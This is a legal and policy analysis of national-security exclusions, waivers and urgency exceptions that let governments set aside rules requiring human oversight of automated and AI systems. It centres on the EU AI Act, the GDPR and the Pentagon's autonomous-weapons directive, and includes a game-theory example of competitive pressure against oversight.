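# National-security exemptions and emergency suspensions of rules that require human involvement

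## Human-involvement rules and the ways they are switched off

A human-involvement rule is a binding rule that requires a person to take part in, supervise or be able to review a decision or task that a machine could handle alone. Lawmakers and government departments have written such rules for credit decisions, border checks, software and weapons. Most have exceptions, many of which concern the armed forces, the intelligence services, the police or emergencies.

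Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A decision is solely automated if a machine makes it without meaningful human involvement. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organisation may leave such a decision to a machine if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. The organisation must then provide safeguards, which may include a way to get a person to intervene.

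The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) starts earlier, at the design stage. Its main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in certain listed categories. The human oversight clause, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in full, requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. The clause has no track record yet because, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it applies to one group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to the other from 2 August 2028.

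For weapons, the main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its scope includes autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A human on the loop, who can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself, may therefore be enough, and the directive does not require a human in the loop, who must approve each action. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, objects that neither this directive nor its previous version makes clear what an "appropriate level" is.

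The definition covers only binding rules. If it included guidance, every project that ignored a memo would look like a case of a rule being switched off. In 2021, for example, the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which call for oversight and real-time monitoring, among other things. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, later surveyed ten officials who were building ten AI weapons and tools. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But none of these teams needed an exemption or a waiver, because the memo is "not a department instruction",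 as the review's director told KJZZ, and so it falls outside the definition.

### Why the rule may have to bind everyone

Keeping people involved usually takes money and time, and a rival that has dispensed with reviewers may act before a review is finished. The competitive penalty is what an actor loses to rivals because it keeps people involved and they do not. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes one form of it inside the Pentagon, where the human-judgment requirement has long caused friction between buying weapons quickly and reviewing them on legal and ethical grounds.

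An example with invented numbers shows why an actor might give up human involvement that it values. Two rivals, A and B, divide 100 points in proportion to their capability, which is 100 for a rival that automates fully and 90 for one that keeps people involved. Each also values keeping people involved at 2 points, perhaps because it reduces accidents or leaves someone to hold responsible.

If both automate, they split the prize evenly and get 50 points each. If both keep people involved, their capabilities are again equal, so each gets 50 plus the extra 2 points, or 52. If only A keeps people involved, A gets 90/190 of the prize, or 47.4 points, plus the extra 2, for a total of 49.4. B gets the rest of the prize, 52.6 points.

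| | B keeps people involved | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people involved | A 52, B 52 | A 49.4, B 52.6 |
| A automates | A 52.6, B 49.4 | A 50, B 50 |

A is 0.6 points better off if it automates, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore automate and finish with 50 points, although both would prefer 52. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because the competitive penalty (2.6 points of the prize) is larger than the value each rival puts on human involvement (2 points). If they had valued it at 3 points, each would have kept people involved without any law.

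A collective mandate, which is a human-involvement rule imposed on all competitors at once, removes the penalty for complying, because neither rival loses ground when both must comply. Exceptions are delicate because they can bring the penalty back. If only B is released from the rule, A drops to 49.4 and has every reason to ask for its own release. If both are released, they return to 50.

The example assumes that somebody enforces the rule, that no third rival falls outside it, and that the prize stays the same size however capable the competitors become. These assumptions are fairly reasonable for firms in a single market, and the two EU laws come close to collective mandates because they bind competing firms across the EU. The assumptions are much less reasonable for states. The Pentagon's directive binds one military and none of its adversaries, so the US military's position resembles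 that of A when B has automated.

American policy now describes the situation in roughly those terms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, asserts that competitors use AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum offers no evidence for this, and its drafters had a reason to put the point strongly because they were arguing for faster adoption. In the example, though, an actor that believes its rival has automated will count its own restraint as a loss, whether or not the belief is correct.

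A customer can also impose the penalty. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as unprecedented coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic had set these limits itself, so they did not bind other suppliers. A statute with the same content would have bound every supplier, and the Pentagon could not have avoided it by pressuring one of them.

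### Five kinds of exception

Even rules that bind everyone can stop applying. The ways this happens differ in who decides, how long the rules stop applying and whether anyone checks the decision afterwards. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual laws depart from it.

| Kind | Who decides | How long | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion: the law never applies to a given field | The lawmaker, when drafting | As long as the law stands | Nobody under that law, though a court may have to decide where the field ends |
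| Derogation: a permitted departure under stated conditions | The lawmaker sets the conditions and an authority or user relies on them | While the conditions hold | A court or regulator, which can ask whether the conditions were present |
| Waiver: release of a particular system or use | A named official | As the waiver or the rule provides, sometimes without limit | Often only other officials |
| Suspension: temporary switching-off for everyone covered | A government or legislature | Usually the length of a war or emergency | The legislature, if it must renew the measure, and sometimes the courts |
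| Deferred review: the machine acts first and a person examines the decision afterwards | The lawmaker, or whoever runs the system | Until the person has looked | The reviewer, after the event |

A scope exclusion is the most complete way to switch off a human-involvement rule. The AI Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, and the Pentagon's weapons directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms. Nobody in an excluded field has to ask for permission or give reasons, so an exclusion leaves no records that outsiders could count. Other law may still apply. International humanitarian law, which includes the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions, governs conduct in armed conflict whether or not the AI Act applies. The hard cases are dual-use systems, which have both civilian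 and military or security uses and can fall inside or outside an exclusion.

A derogation keeps a rule in place but allows exceptions to it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the AI Act adds to its general oversight duty a requirement that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An individual officer cannot make that judgment. The general duty to design for oversight still applies, but a second person no longer has to confirm the match, even though a wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

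The scope of a waiver power depends largely on how it is worded. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security recently revised its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must coordinate with other officials and record the technical and operational reasons, and cannot waive statutes or government-wide policy. The department kept its ban on arrests, searches and benefit refusals based solely on AI output, but the directive's wording seems to allow the officer to waive that ban too, unless another law prevents it.

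The weapons directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review that certain autonomous weapons must otherwise pass, in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. The duty to design for human judgment still applies, but senior officials no longer have to verify that it has been met. Waivers can carry time limits and reporting duties, as those in the White House memorandum do. Those waivers cover a different matter, contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They last a year at most, and the head of the agency must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

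Suspension works more bluntly, since it releases everyone at once. Among domestic competitors it therefore gives nobody an edge. In terms of the two-rival example, a government gains from it only if the rival that matters is outside the rule, as an enemy state is, or if the emergency has itself made the required people scarce. The difficulty with a suspension lies at its end. Somebody has to declare that the emergency is over, and those who have got used to working without the rule may not be keen to see it return. (Legal usage is looser than the table. In the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, the word "derogation" covers wartime suspensions of rights as well.)

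Deferred review looks the mildest, because a person eventually examines the decision. Article 22 can work this way. Where a contract or a statute permits a solely automated decision, human review may come only after the person affected complains. That may be good enough for a refused loan, since the bank can reverse its decision, but it is much less useful when nobody can undo the action, such as a missile strike. Deferred review also barely slows the operator, which makes it attractive to anyone under competitive pressure.

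An authority can also rewrite a rule instead of using an exception. The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the weapons directive. The revision that created Homeland Security's waiver also changed when human oversight is mandatory. The department's directive formerly required oversight for any AI that affected safety or rights, and now requires it for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. A rewrite can have the same result as an exception, so any test of whether human-involvement rules stay in force must also count rewrites that let a machine do alone what the old text reserved for a person.

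### The claim and what would test it

The claim is that human-involvement rules hold only where competition is weak. If so, they will be least dependable in war and in rivalry between states, where a machine's mistake can do the most harm and no higher authority can impose a mandate on all sides.

This reasoning already appears in some official documents. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg News reviewed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, and it suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine is a forecast that a rule may have to go, which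 is weaker evidence than a signed waiver, and officials who want fewer restrictions will tend to mention rivals anyway.

Timing and comparison would provide better evidence for the claim. A government might loosen a rule soon after a rival gains an advantage and restore it once the rivalry eases. Or one army might keep human review where a delay does no harm and drop it where a few seconds matter. That contrast would be strong evidence because much else about the two cases is the same.

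Rules that survive strong competition would count against the claim, as would rules that collapse without any. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a possible example of the first kind. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 praises AI coding tools as a "force multiplier" for speed, but requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. The Pentagon competes about as hard as any organisation. However, the rule is only weeks old, and its drafters may think that unreviewed code would slow them down in the end. If so, the rule's competitive penalty is small or even negative, and it doesn't really test the claim.

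The claim that rules give way under strong competition is true by definition if the only sign of strong competition is that the rule gave way. An observer has to judge the strength of competition separately, by asking how much the human step reduces capability, how many rivals there are and whether the same rule binds them.

Competition also often coincides with other factors that could explain an exception. War brings secrecy, urgency and staff shortages as well as a determined rival. A legislature may leave defence out of a law because it has no power over defence, or because the ministry concerned lobbied well. The informative cases are those where these factors occur separately, such as a field with high stakes and little rivalry, or a fierce rivalry in which all sides have accepted the same rule.

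Finally, a rule can remain in force after the human review it requires has stopped affecting decisions. The AI Act's oversight clause includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A reviewer who has a few seconds per case and never refuses one satisfies many rules as written. Before counting such a rule as having held, one would want to know how often the reviewer refuses a case.

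## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national-security systems

The AI Act places separate human-involvement duties on the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Its exclusion of military, defence and national-security systems can remove both sets of duties.

### The duties in Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 binds the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. According to the text the European Commission publishes, the provider must enable the people overseeing a system to override and stop it, understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and decide when not to use it. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or tell the customer which ones to put in place. How much the provider must do depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

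Apart from requiring two people to check remote biometric matches, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. A system may act by itself as long as a competent person monitors it and can intervene, an arrangement known as a human on the loop.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a high-risk system's user, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls, normally for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. A public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the EU's register.

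The two articles depend on each other because, to intervene effectively, operators need both the authority to press a stop button and a system whose output they can understand. Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

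### The wording of the exclusion

The exclusion is in Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full. Under its opening provision, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect member states' powers over national security. On its own, this provision changes little, since an EU regulation cannot govern matters outside EU law. It also doesn't define where the scope of EU law ends.

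The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "with or without modification ...". The words "in so far" tie the exclusion to the system's purpose at a given time, so the same software can move in or out of the Act's scope when that purpose changes.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion less strictly than it appears to. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the Act, covers systems with both military and other uses. As the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* sets out, a company that markets a system for both defence and policing must make it comply with the Act. An army that buys the system can still use it for military purposes outside the Act. A product marketed only to civilians also leaves the Act's scope when an army puts it to military use. "Exclusively" thus applies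 separately to each sale and each use. If it applied to the system's whole life, a single civilian use would bring every military use under the Act, which recital 24 rules out.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". It therefore covers a private contractor that runs surveillance for an intelligence service, but not an army doing civilian work. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) confirm that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best available indication of how the Commission reads it.

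The last paragraph deals with systems that never enter the EU market. The Act normally covers a foreign system if someone uses its output in the EU, but not if the output serves only military, defence or national-security purposes. A European intelligence service can therefore receive face matches from an American partner, and the Act does not require anyone to show that a person could have overridden them.

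Recital 24 justifies the military and national-security exclusions differently. For defence, it cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and the special character of national and common EU defence policy. According to the recital, public international law already governs defence policy and is therefore the more fitting framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, the recital cites the sole responsibility that Article 4(2) leaves to each member state, the operational needs of the work and the national rules that govern it. It does not cite international law in this part of the justification. Under this reasoning, military systems excluded from the AI Act should come under law shared by all states, while excluded intelligence systems come under each country's own rules.

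### How national security entered the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of that year, added "or national security" in a compromise text. It justified the addition by citing the EU treaty rule that national security is the responsibility of the member states. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, by the civil-society group European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), compares the two versions.

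In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the AI Act's wording to a proposed privacy regulation for electronic communications. Member states responded to a 2020 Court of Justice judgment against them by seeking an exception to that regulation in 2021, which covered private companies as well as public bodies. The AI Act repeats that exception almost word for word.

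France then defended the exclusion most strongly. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from the closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. The minutes for 18 November 2022 record France's representative as insisting that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. The word "maintained" fits the Slovenian text of a year before, which already contained the exclusion France was defending. The Council adopted its negotiating position in December 2022, with national security still outside the Act.

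Civil-society groups continued to oppose the exclusion. In September 2023, Amnesty International (2023) published an open letter asking for case-by-case exceptions instead of a blanket one. The final talks between Council, Parliament and Commission began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. A source on Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over the exclusion was among the toughest, "and we lost it". The adopted clause is broader than Slovenia's draft. It adds "defence", covers civilian products that an army adopts with or without modification, and extends to private contractors.

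Rivalry comes up in the minutes, but in a different argument. In November 2023 France warned that companies might move to regions with less regard for fundamental rights if the Act did not permit wider use of the technologies under discussion. The stated reason for the national-security clause was who has the power to legislate, though that may or may not have been the real reason.

### Does the exclusion go further than the Court allows?

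The critics' case starts from two Court of Justice judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British scheme under which telecoms companies passed bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required telecoms companies to retain customer data. The governments argued that national security put these schemes beyond EU law. The Court accepted that member states define their own security interests, but held that a national-security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

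According to Verfassungsblog, *La Quadrature du Net* also confined the national-security exception to government activities that don't involve private companies. If so, the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" in the AI Act contradicts the Court's ruling. This conflict matters in practice because security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI systems without industry. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law has the rank of treaty law here and therefore overrides the Act. Maggiore and colleagues quote her on this point, so the two accounts are not independent.

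In some ways, a better argument against the exclusion is that the AI Act regulates products. ECNL points out that the Act sets minimum standards so that a product is accurate, robust and secure and does what its specification promises, but does not tell a security service whom to watch or which threats to take seriously. A government can keep full control of its security policy and still buy equipment that meets a common standard. A security service has no obvious interest in a system that its own staff cannot understand or stop. According to ECNL's summary, Korff's (2022) *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, written for ECNL, concludes that exemptions must be proportionate and must not undermine other EU law, so a blanket exemption is not permissible.

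Defenders of the exclusion can argue that the EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union explicitly leaves national security to the member states. The European Commission's guidelines note that the AI Act rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection. Neither power covers organising armies or intelligence services. A requirement that an operator be able to halt a system can affect how a missile-defence battery or a surveillance operation works, even if it looks like a product standard.

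Supporters of the exclusion can also argue that international humanitarian law is better suited to military systems because it regulates attacks themselves, whereas the AI Act covers product categories and conformity checks.

The dispute between the two sides depends on whether the Court based its limits on the wording of an EU directive or on the EU treaties. In both cases the directive already bound the telecoms companies. It had its own exclusion for state security, which the Court read as covering only the activities of the state itself. If that reading came from the directive's wording, the legislature was free to write a wider exclusion into the AI Act, and it did so with the phrase "regardless of the type of entity". If the reading came from the treaties, the legislature was not free to do so. The judgments give some support to each view. Prabu and Wisniak, who work for ECNL, want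 courts to apply the case law strictly, but their paper *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026) lists as an open question whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI systems.

The critics therefore have a good case that the exclusion is unwise, but a weaker one that it is unlawful. The defenders' case is stronger for military systems than for national-security systems. International humanitarian law offers an alternative to the Act for weapons in an armed conflict, although it has no general rule that a person must be able to stop a machine. It offers no alternative for an intelligence service that scans crowds in peacetime, where the exclusion rests on the division of powers between the EU and its member states and on national rules of uneven quality.

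Even if the exclusion survives a challenge, the Court can limit it by deciding what counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it defined the term as the interest in protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism and other activities that could seriously destabilise the country. According to the guidelines, road safety and the administration of justice fall outside this definition. The Court also distinguished threats to national security from the general and permanent risk of serious crime and unrest, which is a matter of public security and remains subject to EU law. In the later *SpaceNet* judgment, it held that a state could order indiscriminate data retention only if it faced a threat that was "genuine and present or foreseeable".

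This test is hard to combine with Article 14. A judge can assess whether a threat was serious and specific when the authorities used a system, but a provider has to decide whether to design for human oversight years earlier, when nobody knows what the threat will be. Verfassungsblog similarly argues that nobody can draw the Court's distinction in advance, when a company is producing a system and placing it on the market. A provider that wants to avoid the Act can label its product "for national security only", and any correction comes later, when the customer uses it for something else.

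### One face-recognition system and four users

Suppose that in 2028 a company builds a system that compares faces in camera footage with a watch list, and sells it only to an army. By then, Article 14 applies to this kind of system.

An army that uses an AI system to identify enemy commanders is using it for an exclusively military purpose, so the human oversight requirements in Article 14 do not apply, although international humanitarian law does if there is an armed conflict. The exclusion would not apply if the same soldiers used the system to reunite families in a refugee camp, because recital 24 treats humanitarian purposes as outside it. Peacekeeping is less clear. ECNL asked during the drafting whether it counted as a military purpose, and the final text does not define "military purpose".

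The army then passes the system to an intelligence service, which uses it to look for members of a terrorist cell. Article 14 still does not apply. The guidelines give almost the same example and extend it to a private operator working at the intelligence agency's request. If the footage comes from a shopping centre's cameras, data-protection law may still apply.

Next, a border force borrows the system to search footage from a ferry terminal for people under an entry ban. Article 14 now applies, because border control is not in itself national security and remote biometric identification is on the high-risk list. (A passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their own passport photo is not remote biometric identification.) Under the guidelines, the Act also covers Frontex, the EU's border agency. If a government says its border force is looking for saboteurs, the outcome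 depends on whether the threat meets the Court's definition. Officials of the same government will be the first to judge that.

Finally, a city police force uses the system to find a robbery suspect in recorded footage. Article 14 also applies here, subject to the Act's special rules for police. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could freely point AI surveillance at a protest if they had national-security concerns. The Commission's guidelines, issued two weeks later, contradict the broadest version of that warning because they class work against crime and threats to public security as law enforcement, which the Act covers. The warning still applies where a government insists that a protest endangers the state.

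If the company had offered the system to all four customers from the start, it would have had to build in the Article 14 features before the first sale.

| User and purpose | Article 14, if the company sold only to the army | Article 14, if the company offered it to all four | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, identifying enemy commanders | Does not apply | Applies to the product | Does not apply |
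| Intelligence service, looking for a terrorist cell | Does not apply | Applies to the product | Does not apply |
| Border force, enforcing entry bans | Applies from the change of purpose | Applies | Applies |
| City police, finding a robbery suspect | Applies | Applies | Applies |

When a company sells the same system to civilian and security customers, the army and the intelligence service receive a system that can be stopped, but the Act does not require them to put a trained person in charge of it. This may still be an improvement. Verfassungsblog suggests that separate products for national security may not be profitable, in which case the exclusion would have less practical effect than its wording implies. This prediction becomes less convincing as European defence budgets grow and demand for defence-only products rises.

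### Military systems that move into civilian life

Recital 24 limits the exclusion by bringing a military or national-security system under the Act if someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. The organisation that uses it for the new purpose must ensure the system complies, and the European Commission's guidelines specify that the organisation must verify this before the use begins.

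The Act treats anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose as its new provider. The border force in the example would therefore take on Article 14's design duties for software it did not write. Meeting them would be hard because the force would need to know how the system works and where it fails, and the company or the army may keep that information secret.

Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports the main doubts about assessing military AI when it is transferred to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argues that this is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data and trained the models. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX fears that systems built on classified or skewed military data will fail civilian standards. Emanuele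 Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that the sector is unregulated, arguing that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice.

Armies probably do test what they buy, as Gambula argues. But combat tests do not show how often a system misidentifies people in a railway station, or whether a police officer can tell when to distrust it.

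Another weakness is that no EU institution has the authority to track dual-use systems once an EU-funded military project ends, according to Besliu. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, has supported FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. HENSOLDT and Indra take part in these projects and also develop dual-use systems. HENSOLDT said that nobody had deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes, and Besliu reports no case in which a funded system entered civilian use without a check.

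There can be no direct evidence of how Article 14 works until it applies. Even for the Act's outright bans, which became enforceable in August 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found about half a year later that no regulator had announced any action. The wait may be longer for public authorities, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave long transition periods to systems already in service before a cut-off date. A police force with an older system could therefore have years before Article 14 affects it. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* claims that public authorities' high-risk systems are exempt until at least 2031, which seems too sweeping because the long transition periods were reserved for those older systems.

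Governments have a record of stretching the national-security label in other settings. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, was nominally a national-security product, but ECNL notes allegations that authorities also used it for law enforcement and abused it in that role.

Prabu and Wisniak describe a more mundane case from Spain, where the campaign group Civio asked in 2018 for the source code of BOSCO, an algorithm that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The government refused, partly on national-security grounds. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered access. In Serbia, which is outside the EU, the government also cited national security when it withheld a welfare algorithm from the country's equality commissioner.

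Both cases were about access to information, not human oversight, and neither involved the AI Act. They do show that a government may apply the national-security label to matters far removed from terrorism. The Spanish case also shows that a court can correct this, though Civio waited seven years and had to know that the system existed before it could sue. People whom a secret system has flagged will rarely know that it exists.

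Hungary used face recognition against people at banned Pride events, and France put AI-assisted cameras on the streets for the 2024 Olympics. Prabu and Wisniak report that neither government had invoked national security for this, but they worry that governments could easily claim the exclusion for such uses later. So far, the two cases are evidence about ordinary policing and do not show that Article 2(3) has failed.

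### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the EU, with 46 member states and its own human-rights court. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is a treaty that countries outside Europe can also join. The treaty's oversight duty is far more general than the one in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Countries that join must have oversight requirements that are adequate for the context and risks, but the treaty does not list what an operator must be able to do.

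Article 3 of the convention treats national defence and national security separately, whereas the AI Act groups them together. It excludes matters of national defence from the convention's scope entirely. A country also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but this exemption comes with the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human-rights obligations, and the country's democratic institutions. That condition makes the national-security exemption closer to a derogation than to a scope exclusion.

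The condition mostly refers to duties that countries already have, and the convention has no court of its own to enforce it. Prabu and Wisniak count the convention's exemption, along with the AI Act's exclusion, as a regulatory gap. A Verfassungsblog post argues that even this exemption is hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member of the Council of Europe, does not exclude national security from its scope. Someone whom an intelligence service has watched with AI can therefore bring a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, whatever the AI Act and the AI convention exclude. The court can examine whether the surveillance was lawful and proportionate, but only after the event, and neither treaty gives it a specific rule requiring that a person be able to stop the system.

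## Urgency exceptions inside the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers police, border and asylum authorities unless they use a system exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, but it relaxes several human checks for them. National law can remove one check permanently, and in urgent cases police can start using a system first and ask a judge or regulator for approval afterwards. Only the rules on live face recognition have much practical effect so far, because the 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed most of the others.

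### The second person who confirms a match

Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the system's operator to be one of the two, so in practice the rule often adds just one person.

The power to drop the requirement for two checks in policing, migration, border control and asylum does not depend on urgency and has no time limit in the text published by the European Commission. A parliament that considers the requirement disproportionate could therefore drop the second check at every border post in the country, even on quiet days.

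The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists software that finds public figures in media archives as an example of remote biometric identification. A broadcaster using such software will need two people to confirm a match before acting on it, while a police force preparing an arrest may need only one, which is a little odd. A second check is a greater burden at a busy border than in an archive, but lawmakers could have addressed that by making an exception only for urgent cases.

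Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office has said that member states may make the Act's rules stricter but not looser, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. However, they can loosen the rule in Article 14(5), because the Act itself gives them that choice.

### Live searches without prior authorisation

The Act treats live and recorded images differently. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that a live system captures and compares faces as people pass, while a "post" system searches existing material such as CCTV recordings. Article 5 bans police from using live systems in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions that each member state can choose to adopt.

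The first exception covers searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second covers imminent threats to life or physical safety and threats of a terrorist attack. The third covers suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*.

Even then, police need authorisation before each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In "a duly justified situation of urgency" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*), they may begin without it if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data, results and outputs. Under recital 35, in the copy published by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, they must delete images the system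 captured but not material they lawfully obtained under another law.

The test for urgency is strict on paper. Getting authorisation first must have been "effectively and objectively impossible", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*. Police must also limit the search to the absolute minimum and explain why they did not ask earlier. In practice, the exception is harder to claim where a duty judge can be reached by telephone all night than where courts close on Friday afternoon.

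The 24-hour limit applies only to requesting authorisation, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision. Unless national law sets one, a search could run for days while the judge considers the request. In urgent cases, police can also postpone registering the system in the EU database, but they must still complete the fundamental-rights impact assessment, a written study of whom the system may harm and how, before using the system.

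Even in urgent cases, nobody may take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output. Someone must first weigh the reported match or find other evidence. It will be hard to enforce a standard for how carefully the match is weighed, because an officer who glances at two photographs and agrees with the system has arguably added a human judgment.

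### Searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) regulates searches of recorded footage for a person suspected or convicted of a crime. Its safeguards resemble those for live searches but are looser in several ways.

| | Live search, Article 5 | Recorded footage, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
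| When police may ask afterwards | Only in urgent cases | In any case |
| Latest time for the request | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Uses that need no authorisation | None | First identification of a potential suspect, based on objective facts linked to the offence |
| After a refusal | Stop; delete data, results and outputs | Stop; delete the linked personal data |
| Adverse decision based solely on the output | Forbidden | Forbidden |
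| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

In its summary above the article, the European Commission writes that police must "obtain" authorisation within 48 hours, but the binding text requires them only to request it in that time. More important, police can make this later request even when there is no emergency. The need for speed is hard to accept as a justification, because a recording will usually still be available after the judge has read the file.

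The exception for a first identification may matter more than the extra 24 hours. When police have a face but no name, a false match can make an uninvolved person a suspect without a judge having to be involved. The ban on relying solely on the system's output still prohibits arresting that person on the match alone.

The Slovenian group Danes je nov dan calls the distinction between live and recorded searches arbitrary in EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025). It argues that police who search recordings of a protest can violate rights just as severely as police who watch it live, and warns that they could identify protesters without suspecting a crime. That warning overstates what the text allows, because Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of an offence or a missing person. Still, a single broken window at a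 march might count as a link to an offence, and the protesters' protection would then depend largely on how strictly a judge limits the search.

### Systems that enter service before their assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must normally complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. Article 46 allows exceptions because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 130*, rapid access to innovative technology may be crucial for health, safety and society as a whole.

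The ordinary route is a waiver from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products. It can authorise a specific system for a limited period while the system is still being assessed. For police and migration systems, the data-protection authority takes this role. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46* lists the permitted grounds: exceptional reasons of public security or of protecting life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets.

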